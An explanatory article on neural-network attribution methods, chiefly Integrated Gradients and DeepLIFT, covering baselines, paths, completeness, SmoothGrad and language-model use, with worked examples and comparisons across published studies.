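# Attribution methods for profiling what a neural network attends to: Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

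## What does it mean to say that a network attends to something?

Attribution methods measure how much each part of an input contributed to a particular output of a neural network. If an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", an attribution method scores each pixel, or each patch of pixels, for its contribution to that label. Software usually lays these scores over the photograph as a coloured heatmap. Engineers use heatmaps to check single decisions, and they average scores over many inputs to describe what a model relies on in general. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, which date from 2016 and 2017, are among the best-known attribution methods, but they do not all measure the same thing.

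A neural network is a calculation in layers, each made up of many neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for a given input. Training fixes the weights, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

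The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose "dog" has a logit of 2 and "cat", the only other class, has a logit of 1. The probability of "dog" is then 0.73. If the "cat" logit falls to 0, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.88, although the "dog" logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses raw scores for this reason. Other researchers attribute the probability, so two heatmaps "for dog" may concern different quantities.

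The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes very slightly. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises the "dog" logit by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate it, works back from the output. It multiplies the weights and the slopes of the neurons' activation functions along each route to an input, then adds up the products. A ReLU neuron whose total input is negative has a slope of zero, so routes through it add nothing to the gradient. One backward pass gives the gradient for every input.

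An attribution is one number per input feature, for one chosen output, on one input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a list as long as the input. In their heatmaps, red marks features that raise the chosen output and blue marks features that lower it. Hidden neurons can receive scores in the same way as pixels. Researchers also call the score relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity or saliency, and Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, report that these words are treated as synonyms. This is unfortunate because some of them name different quantities.

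### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

If a model computes f = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 6, then f = 9. Which input matters more?

A slight increase in a raises f three times as much as the same increase in b, so a has three times the sensitivity, which is what the gradient measures. But b contributes more to the output, accounting for 6 of the 9 units while a accounts for 3. Another measure is how much f falls when an input is removed. Setting a to zero lowers f by 3, and setting b to zero lowers it by 6, so the removal effects equal the contributions.

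That agreement depends on taking "removed" to mean "set to zero". Suppose that a is usually 0 and b is usually 5 in the data, and that the engineer replaces each input with its usual value instead. Removing b then lowers the output by only 1, and a ranks first again.

| Input | Sensitivity | Contribution relative to zero | Drop in f when set to zero | Drop in f when set to its usual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
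| a = 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b = 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Contribution, too, is measured against a comparison input, usually called the baseline. With a baseline of a = 0, b = 5, the contributions would also become 3 and 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the baseline by arguing that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For image classifiers, they suggest a black image to represent absence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the average input, a training sample and a blurred copy of the image.

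Each of these rankings is right for a different question. Ancona and colleagues give the example of holding $100,000 in an investment that will be worth 1.05 times its present value in ten years and $1,000 in one that will be worth 10 times its present value. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the sensitivities, 1.05 and 10. Accounting for the final $115,000 requires the contributions, $105,000 and $10,000, which rank the investments in the opposite order.

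In a linear model, an input's contribution equals the effect of removing it, once the baseline is chosen. In a nonlinear network, the two can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, at a = 1 and b = 3 with a baseline of zero. The output is 1. Removing either input reduces it to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1, and the effects add up to twice the output. If contributions must add up to the output, that 1 has to be divided between the inputs. Integrated Gradients gives all of it to a, while a rule from the economics of cost sharing gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. One score per input cannot fully describe how inputs interact. Ancona and colleagues proved, for the methods they compared, that such scores can predict the effect of removing every possible group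 of inputs only when the model behaves linearly.

All of these quantities describe the model, not the world it was trained on. Setting b to zero in the formula leaves a unchanged, but in reality whatever lowered b might well have changed a too. Sarpong and Commey call confusing attribution with real-world causation a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

### Attention weights and human gaze

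In this literature, "the network attends to the dog" is shorthand for "the dog's pixels influence the output". The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which in the terms above describes sensitivity. The shorthand is a problem only because "attention" already has two other meanings.

One meaning of "attend" comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and updates each token's internal representation by mixing in information from other tokens. Attention weights are the proportions of the mix, positive numbers that add up to one. Each token contributes its weight multiplied by a vector, called its value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing. Attention weights can therefore be misleading when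 read as importance scores, although they look much like them.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that on a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B, a large open language model, goes to the marker that opens the text, which carries almost no meaning. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues interpret the pattern as a way for part of the network to do nothing when it has nothing to contribute. But when they deleted the marker from the input to a smaller model, Gemma 7B, the effect of changing a single word spread much further through the rest of the text. A weight of 80% therefore overstates how much the token contributes directly, while a contribution near zero would understate the effect of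 removing it.

Researchers were arguing over attention weights before large language models were common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradients, word by word, in older, recurrent text classifiers. The rank correlation was about 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They could also rearrange the weights drastically without changing the output. In one hostile review, they shifted attention from "waste" to "was" and the predicted score stayed at 0.01. In a simpler network that only averages its words, the correlations rose to about 0.65 on both datasets, so the gap depends on how much the network mixes information across words before the attention step. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded more mildly that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter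 replied that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation in every case, and proposed tests for when it might serve as one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises the exchange.

More recent experiments on language models also lend some support to the critics. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. Two models behaved as before, one showed early signs of harm, and in a fourth the gains and losses roughly cancelled. The result is only suggestive, because the largest model had 3.2 billion parameters and the increase in attention was confirmed only between nearby tokens, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied models told not to use a certain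 word. The share of attention on that word within the instruction was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it complied.

The other meaning of "attend" is the human one. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, separate "active" attention, the weights a model applies while it runs, from "passive" attention, the features that drive its output. Attribution maps measure passive attention. In the earlier studies they review, passive maps resemble human gaze more than active weights do, but the overlap is only partial and has shrunk as image models have become more accurate. Gaze is also an imprecise standard, because it varies between people. In their own experiment, 49 people looked at 200 photographs, and the average correlation between two people's gaze maps for the same photograph and task was only about 0.25.

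Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, treat eye-tracking data as the ground truth for model heatmaps. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model resembles people, but it cannot show that a heatmap is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network uses. If a classifier recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, the heatmap should highlight the leaf, wherever people look. Measured resemblance also depends on the metric. On medical images, Stefani and colleagues found a model whose maps scored almost perfectly on two measures of similarity to gaze but close to zero on correlation. *HumanVQA* (2026) prints model and human maps side by side, but red marks regions where masking hurts the model in one and regions where people looked in the other. It compares only how spread out the maps are, and presents that comparison as preliminary.

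### From a heatmap to a fingerprint

A heatmap shows the attributions for one input, while an attribution profile summarises them over many. The simplest profile is an average, which Stefani and colleagues define as the expected attribution over the data. In a typical case, *Anticipation Before Action* (2026) trained five networks to tell from brain-wave recordings whether a person was about to select something or was only observing, then averaged the attributions over correctly classified trials and participants. In one network the average peaked along the midline towards the back of the head. This average is meaningful because each electrode sits in the same place in every recording, whereas the same pixel can show different things in different photographs.

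A profile describes the data as well as the model. For f = 3a + b, the average sensitivities are 3 and 1 on any dataset. The average contributions are three times the mean of a, and the mean of b, so they depend on the dataset. If a is negative as often as it is positive, its contributions can average to zero even though a affects every output.

People may hope to use such a profile as a fingerprint in one of two senses. An identity fingerprint shows which network produced an output, while a behavioural fingerprint is supposed to be a stable sign of how a model behaves. Human fingerprints are only the first kind, since they identify a person but reveal nothing about character.

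A profile can work as a behavioural fingerprint only if it depends on what the network learned. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes of colour, outlines the dog in any photograph without any training. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses it to warn that if an attribution method produces much the same picture for any network, a profile built from those pictures describes the photographs rather than the network.

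The profile would also have to stay the same when behaviour stays the same. Sundararajan and colleagues require this of single attributions. Two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs should get equal scores, however they are built. Suppose one network computes 3a + b with two hidden neurons holding 3a and b, and another computes it with neurons holding 2a and a + b. Their gradients with respect to a and b are identical, yet at a = 1, b = 6 the hidden neurons contribute 3 and 6 in one network and 2 and 7 in the other. A profile over neurons can therefore fail this requirement even when a profile over inputs meets it. That failure would be useful in an identity fingerprint, which is meant to distinguish networks that behave alike.

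The profile would also have to change when the network's behaviour changes. Nielsen and colleagues ask for this on single images. If an attacker's invisible alterations flip the network's decision, the heatmap should change markedly, but harmless alterations of the same size should leave it unchanged. For a profile, the chosen inputs must also exercise the behaviour in question. If 3a + b becomes 3a + 10b, a contribution profile computed from data in which b is always zero will not change.

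### The line from 2013 to 2017

Simonyan and colleagues made the first well-known gradient heatmaps for deep image networks in 2013, crediting a similar technique from 2010 by David Baehrens and others. They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient of the class score, which took one backward pass and no labels beyond the class names. The maps were good enough to locate objects with a 46.4% error rate in that year's ImageNet challenge, against 29.9% for a winner trained on the task. But gradient maps were noisy, and they were prone to saturation, where the gradient falls to zero once an input has had its full effect, even though the input matters. Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues addressed saturation in 2016 and 2017 with DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues stopped the backward pass at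 the last convolutional layer, where the map is coarser but easier to connect with objects. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

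## What do gradients and Integrated Gradients measure?

The plain gradient is the slope of the output at one input. For f = 3a + b it is the same everywhere, but in a neural network it changes from one input to the next, so a gradient heatmap shows only how the output responds to small changes in that photograph. Ancona and colleagues point out that the 2013 maps by Simonyan and colleagues also cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, because they use only the gradient's absolute value.

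Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the value of the input. For 3a + b, this gives 3a and b, the contributions relative to zero. In a nonlinear network, where the slope can change, the product is how much the output would fall if the slope stayed constant as the input went to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed the method in 2016 because it made heatmaps sharper, though Ancona and colleagues note that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers working on language models later rediscovered the method and renamed it attribution patching.

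### Saturation

The slope often changes with the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU neuron, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output is 0 at x = 0, rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2, a slight change in x has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though x is the only input and must be responsible for the rise from 0 to 1.

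Large image classifiers saturate too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gave Inception V4 a series of images that changed gradually from a baseline into a photograph. The score for the correct class rose and then flattened long before the photograph was complete, so a gradient taken at the complete photograph is measured where the score barely changes along this path.

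### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated Gradients takes the slope at many points between the baseline and the input, and averages it. For feature i, the attribution is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. At α = 0.5, every pixel is halfway between its baseline value and its input value. The integral is the average slope for feature i along the straight line from x′ to x, and the factor in front of it is the change in that feature's value from baseline to input.

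In the saturated example x travels a distance of 2. Four equal steps, with the slope taken in the middle of each, give these values:

| Step | x at the midpoint | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so x receives the whole change in the output. Integrated Gradients therefore measures contribution, and a feature can have a large score even when the output is completely insensitive to it at the input.

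### Why the scores add up

With many features, the attributions still add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that integrating a rate of change gives the total change. As α rises, the output changes at a rate equal to a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the output's current slope with respect to that feature times the feature's total change from x′ to x. Integrating the sum from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). Integrating each term separately gives that feature's attribution, so the attributions have the same total.

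Because of completeness, the scores can be read as shares of the model's output. For a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues calculated that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and unbonded pairs contributed −3%.

The original proof of completeness, by Sundararajan and colleagues, assumed only that the output is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. These conditions are not enough. Cantor's staircase meets both and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0. Lerma and Lucas (2021) closed this gap in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. They proved completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, which covers common networks, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point on the path. This last condition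 fails for max(a, b) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the path runs along the crease where a = b and the function has no gradient there.

Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a check on the numerical error. Sundararajan and colleagues' approximation formula uses the slope at the end of each step. In the saturated example, it yields 0.8 with five steps and 0.96 with 25, against a true value of 1. This shortfall is the completeness gap, and a large one means more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. A small gap doesn't guarantee that the individual attributions are accurate, since errors in different features can cancel. It also doesn't help in choosing a baseline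 or a path, because the gap becomes small for any choice with enough steps.

### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues had no correct heatmaps to check theirs against. They considered deleting the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how much the network's output score dropped, but the score might drop only because the network had never seen an image damaged that way. So they turned to axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have.

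| Axiom | Requirement | Does gradient × input meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score | No, because of saturation |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal scores | Yes |
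| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores | Yes |
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) | No |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values, in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores | Yes |

Integrated Gradients meets all six properties, while DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance. The 2017 paper also includes a uniqueness theorem, which people sometimes cite as proof that Integrated Gradients is the correct method. According to the theorem, any method that satisfies dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness must add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, and the straight path is the only one that preserves symmetry.

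Neither step holds as originally stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain that the first needs an extra axiom that no feature may get a negative score if moving features towards their input values never lowers the output. Even with this addition, the axioms allow averages over many paths as well as single paths. Sundararajan and colleagues knew of one such average, the cost-sharing rule that divides min(a, b) equally. It averages over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input, one at a time. They objected mainly to the amount of computation it requires, since an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 factorial orders.

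Lerma and Lucas refuted the second step with a curved path that becomes straight whenever two features start at the same value and end at the same value. Symmetry restricts the path only in that case, so the curved path satisfies it. They admit that the construction is artificial and see no reason to stop using the straight line.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved several corrected versions. One adds the requirement that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not affect the scores. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies both this requirement and symmetry among those that use a single path on which no feature reverses direction. Another version starts from a rule for dividing credit among the factors of a product. For f = a¹⁰⁰ × b, with a = b = 2 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns 100/101 of the output to a, because a supplies 100 of the 101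 factors, while the cost-sharing rule gives each input half. The first answer seems better here, but someone who wants to know which inputs were indispensable might prefer the second. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. They proved that certain rules, applied to a given baseline, lead to Integrated Gradients. The theorems don't establish whether those rules suit a particular purpose, and all of them take the baseline as given.

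### The baseline sets the question

Integrated Gradients attributes the difference between the output f(x) and the baseline output f(x′) to the input features. In the saturated example, x gets a score of 1 with a baseline of 0, and a score of 0 with a baseline of 1.5. Both scores are correct, because the output is already 1 at 1.5 and doesn't change between there and x.

The usual baseline for photographs is black. A black pixel is already at its baseline value, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the pixel scores zero however much the network relies on it. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the heatmap for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of any other single colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead. Sturmfels and colleagues also describe a hypothetical medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a reading of zero,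 which would be fatal, an all-zero baseline gives blood sugar no importance.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that has a near-zero score and also carries no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because an attacker can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions computed with that image as the baseline could show traces of the microscope.

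Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a black baseline. A blurred copy of the photograph does not hide any single colour, but it gives more weight to edges and fine texture because blurring barely changes smooth areas. Setting each pixel as far as possible from its actual value guarantees a difference everywhere, but the resulting baseline still contains much information about the original. Random noise will match some pixels by chance, and those pixels will receive little or no attribution.

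Averaging over many baselines reduces the effect of any single one. Erion and colleagues' Expected Gradients usually draws its baselines from the training data. Each sample combines a random training image with a random point on the line from that image to the input, and multiplies the slope at that point by the difference between the two images. Averaged over enough samples, the scores add up to the output on the input minus the average output on the training data. If baselines of 0 and 1.5 are equally likely in the saturated example, x gets a score of 0.5. The method therefore addresses why the output is higher for this photograph than for a typical one. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the sum converges more slowly than with a single baseline, and they concede that one must now choose a distribution instead of a baseline.

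No replacement performs best in every case. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) scored how well heatmaps matched regions that human annotators had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | ImageNet photographs | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Average over black and white | 0.667 | 0.824 |
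| Average over two random images | 0.689 | 0.791 |

The ranking reverses between the two datasets. Agreement with people doesn't measure how faithful an attribution is to the model, but the reversal shows how much a conclusion can depend on a setting many users leave at its default.

More recent work mostly confirms this. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that the baseline is "not a benign implementation detail" because different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations. Sarpong and Commey say the zero baseline is often pathological, and that even the average input, which lies closer to the data, can be highly atypical. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests attribution on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions loop around two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, all three variables got little importance near the centre, as expected for states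 close to the baseline. The paper treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes the question clear, but cautions against using an average state that never occurs.

### The choice of path

For a given input, the baseline fixes the total attribution, but the path affects how much of it each feature gets. Lerma and Lucas use the product f = a × b, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). On the straight path, a and b each get 0.5. If a rises to 1 first, the output stays at 0 until b rises, so b gets 1 and a gets 0. If b rises first, a gets 1 and b gets 0. All three paths satisfy completeness, because the scores sum to 1, the change in output.

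On photographs, the straight path tends to produce speckled heatmaps, with scores scattered over irrelevant background. Kapishnikov and colleagues traced part of this speckle to the later stretch of the path. In their example, the output hardly changed after the first third of the path, but the gradients for individual pixels stayed large. These gradients often don't cancel out, because gradients at different points on the path are correlated, so pixels that contribute nothing to the output still build up scores.

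Their remedy, Guided Integrated Gradients, builds the path in steps, each time moving only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest current gradients towards their final values. On ImageNet photographs, agreement with the annotators rose from 0.655 to 0.712. On retina scans, it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, and rose to 0.863 only when Kapishnikov and colleagues forced the path to rejoin the straight line at 20 points.

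The method keeps completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave additivity, which is part of linearity, for further study. There is little reason to expect it, since the method may choose a different path for the sum of two networks than for either network alone. When two models are compared this way, a difference in scores may also come partly from the paths, because the method will usually choose different paths for networks that behave differently.

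Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, bring in the image's broad structure first and its fine detail last. They decompose the difference between the photograph and the baseline into simple patterns, ranked by how much of the difference each accounts for, and fade them in roughly in that order. They compared ten methods on a score called DiffID, which is higher when adding a heatmap's top pixels quickly restores the classifier's confidence and deleting them quickly destroys it. These are some of the results for ResNet18, an image classifier, on ImageNet:

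| Method | Path | DiffID |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | None, gradient at the input only | 0.104 |
| Integrated Gradients | Straight line from black | 0.159 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | Through images from a generative model | 0.160 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | Pixels with small gradients first | 0.251 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | From a blurred image to a sharp one | 0.312 |
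| Spectral Integrated Gradients | Broad structure first | 0.342 |

Manifold Integrated Gradients (third row) scored within 0.006 of the straight path on all three classifiers that Kim and colleagues tested on ImageNet, even though it is designed to avoid images unlike the training data. The straight path is often criticised for crossing such images, on the grounds that the network's behaviour there is arbitrary. By this measure, unrealistic images may matter less than the order in which the path adds information. The result for Blur Integrated Gradients is harder to interpret because that method changes the baseline as well as the path.

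Spectral Integrated Gradients took about 16% longer than the standard method and did not always score best. On pet breeds with ResNet18, it scored 0.521 and the blur method scored 0.546. In a pilot study on text, it came close to standard Integrated Gradients only when a setting made its path nearly straight. Kim and colleagues also state that their mathematical argument for the path does not guarantee faithfulness, and that the same is true of the straight line.

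### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces speckle without integrating along a path. It adds random noise to copies of the input, calculates the gradient for each copy, and averages the results. This gives the average sensitivity in a neighbourhood around the input, whose size depends on how much noise the user chooses to add.

In the saturated example, with x = 2 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the SmoothGrad score is about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.25, almost all copies stay where the slope is zero, so the score is practically zero. SmoothGrad therefore avoids the saturation problem only if the noise is large enough. Its scores also don't add up to a fixed total.

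Users can also average Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the input. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that this raised agreement with annotators from 0.655 to 0.773 on ImageNet photographs but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.637 on retina scans. They suspect the scans need sparser maps. That would fit the earlier finding by Sundararajan and colleagues that attributions for a retina model concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions.

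Sturmfels and colleagues note that SmoothGrad multiplied by the input closely resembles Expected Gradients with noisy copies of the photograph as baselines. They suggest that its maps are smooth because the noise is independent at each pixel. Neighbouring pixels are normally so alike that a network can rely on one and ignore the rest. The noise makes them less alike, so importance may spread over the whole group. If so, the smoother map partly describes how the network responds to noisy images and is not necessarily a cleaner picture of the original decision.

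### Language models

Integrated Gradients changes an input gradually, which works for the brightness of a pixel but not for a token, since no token lies halfway between "cat" and nothing. For language models, the method therefore uses embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The path runs from a baseline vector to the token's embedding. Each number in the embedding gets a score, and the sum of these scores is the token's score.

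*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) describes a typical setup for a model that reads both text and images. The baseline keeps the prompt's template and special tokens but replaces the user's words with a padding token and the picture with a black one. The attributions explain the logit of the predicted next token. The signed scores satisfy completeness, but for its case study the paper takes their absolute values and reports each token's share, which shows how strongly a token affected the logit but not in which direction.

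Absence is harder to define for a word than for a pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tries three other baselines on the language model RoBERTa: the mask token, which replaces hidden words during training, the padding token, and the average of all embeddings.

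Findings on how well Integrated Gradients works are mixed. *GrAInS* (2025) compared it with plain gradients and SmoothGrad for finding influential tokens, and found it the most reliable for both language models and models that also take images. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that Integrated Gradients "performs poorly for LLMs". In its experiments, the integration path started from all-zero vectors and crossed regions unlike the model's normal inputs. Integrating along this path gave worse attributions than a gradient-based score calculated at the input alone, and took much more computation. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because they compare Integrated Gradients with different alternatives, and *Jacobian Scopes* measures the size of each token's vector of scores instead of summing the signed scores, so its totals no longer satisfy completeness. It therefore seems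 sensible to test a zero baseline on the model in question before relying on it.

The mask token in diffusion language models is a better candidate for the baseline. These models start from masked text and fill in the tokens over several rounds, so they learn to treat the mask as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask's embedding as its baseline for this reason, and argues that ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right, have no trained equivalent. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the entire prompt and compares the model's internal activations with and without the prompt. By completeness, the scores at each round add up exactly to the change in the model's commitment to its own answer when the prompt is inserted. A token's score is positive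 if it pushes the model towards that answer and negative if it holds the model back.

The mask solves only part of the problem, because training covers only the two ends of the path from the mask to the actual token, where the token is either hidden or visible. The blends in between supply most of the gradients in the average, and the model never receives them as inputs in ordinary use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore goes too far in describing the path as made up of states the model was trained on.

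## How does DeepLIFT trace an output back through the layers?

DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs one for every step along its path. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, start from the change in the output between a baseline and the input. They use fixed rules to divide this change among the neurons in the layer below, then divide each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, down to the input features. Methods of this kind are called propagation methods, and the other well-known one is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015.

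### Differences and multipliers

DeepLIFT first runs the network on the input and on the baseline, and records every activation. A neuron's difference from baseline, written Δ, is its activation on the input minus its activation on the baseline. The contribution of neuron x to neuron t is the part of Δt that DeepLIFT assigns to Δx. The contributions of all the neurons that feed t must add up to Δt. When t is the output, this is the completeness property.

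The multiplier from x to t is the contribution divided by Δx. It resembles a gradient, but describes a change of finite size. Multipliers also combine as gradients do:

m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→z)

The sum runs over the neurons yⱼ between x and z. One backward pass therefore gives the multiplier from every input to the output. Multiplying each multiplier by its input's difference from the reference value gives that input's attribution.

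DeepLIFT calculates the individual multipliers with two rules. The Linear rule applies to the weighted sum inside a neuron, where the multiplier is the weight. The neuron's constant has no effect because it is the same in both runs. The Rescale rule applies to the activation function, where the multiplier is Δoutput/Δinput, the function's average slope between its baseline value and its actual value. If Δinput is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

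As an example, a small network takes inputs a and b and computes h = ReLU(1 − a − b) and y = 1 − h. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1).

| Quantity | On the baseline | On the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − a − b | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from a to z is −1, from z to h it is −1/−2 = 0.5, and from h to y it is −1. Their product is 0.5, and since a has changed by 1, its attribution is 0.5. The same calculation gives b 0.5, so the two scores add up to the whole change in y. The gradient gives both inputs 0 because the ReLU is switched off at (1, 1). Removing one input at a time also fails, because y is still 1 when a = 0 and b = 1.

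Gradients also jump at thresholds. A ReLU with a constant of −10 computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the gradient are both zero. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01 but the gradient is 1, so gradient × input gives x a score of 10.01 and assigns −10 to the constant. DeepLIFT, with a baseline of zero, gives x a score of 0.01, and this score grows continuously as x increases.

Completeness can also make scores misleading when the output is a probability. Suppose a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1, receives a + b. When both inputs are at their baseline of zero, the output is 0.5. If a = 100 and b = 0, the output is almost 1 and a gets a score of about 0.5. If b is 100 too, the output barely changes, and each input gets about 0.25. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore attribute the logit, a + b, where a gets 100 in both cases. For a classifier with several classes,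 they subtract each input's average contribution over all the classes, since raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Dividing the credit for a minimum

The Rescale rule has its own weakness, which appears in the earlier example of min(a, b). A network can compute this as a − ReLU(a − b). With a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, the ReLU receives −2 and outputs 0, as it does at the baseline. Its multiplier is therefore 0 and nothing passes back through it, so a gets the entire output of 1 through the separate a term, and b gets none. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer because a is the smaller number all along the path, where the slope for b is zero.

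Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, since the output would have been 0 if b had stayed at 0. Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, treats the positive and negative changes that reach an activation function separately. Here a pushes the ReLU's total up by 1 and b pushes it down by 3. The rule asks what each push does if it comes first and what it does if it comes second, and takes the average:

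- The push of +1 raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1 if it comes first. After the push of −3 it has no effect. The average is 0.5.
- The push of −3 has no effect if it comes first. After the push of +1 it lowers the output from 1 to 0. The average is −0.5.

The ReLU's output has not changed overall, but only because 0.5 and −0.5 cancel. The network subtracts this output from a, so a ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and b with 0.5.

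| Method | Score for a = 1 | Score for b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley values come from the cost-sharing rule described earlier. In larger networks, RevealCancel only approximates them, because at each neuron it compares two groups of inputs in two orders instead of each input separately in every order.

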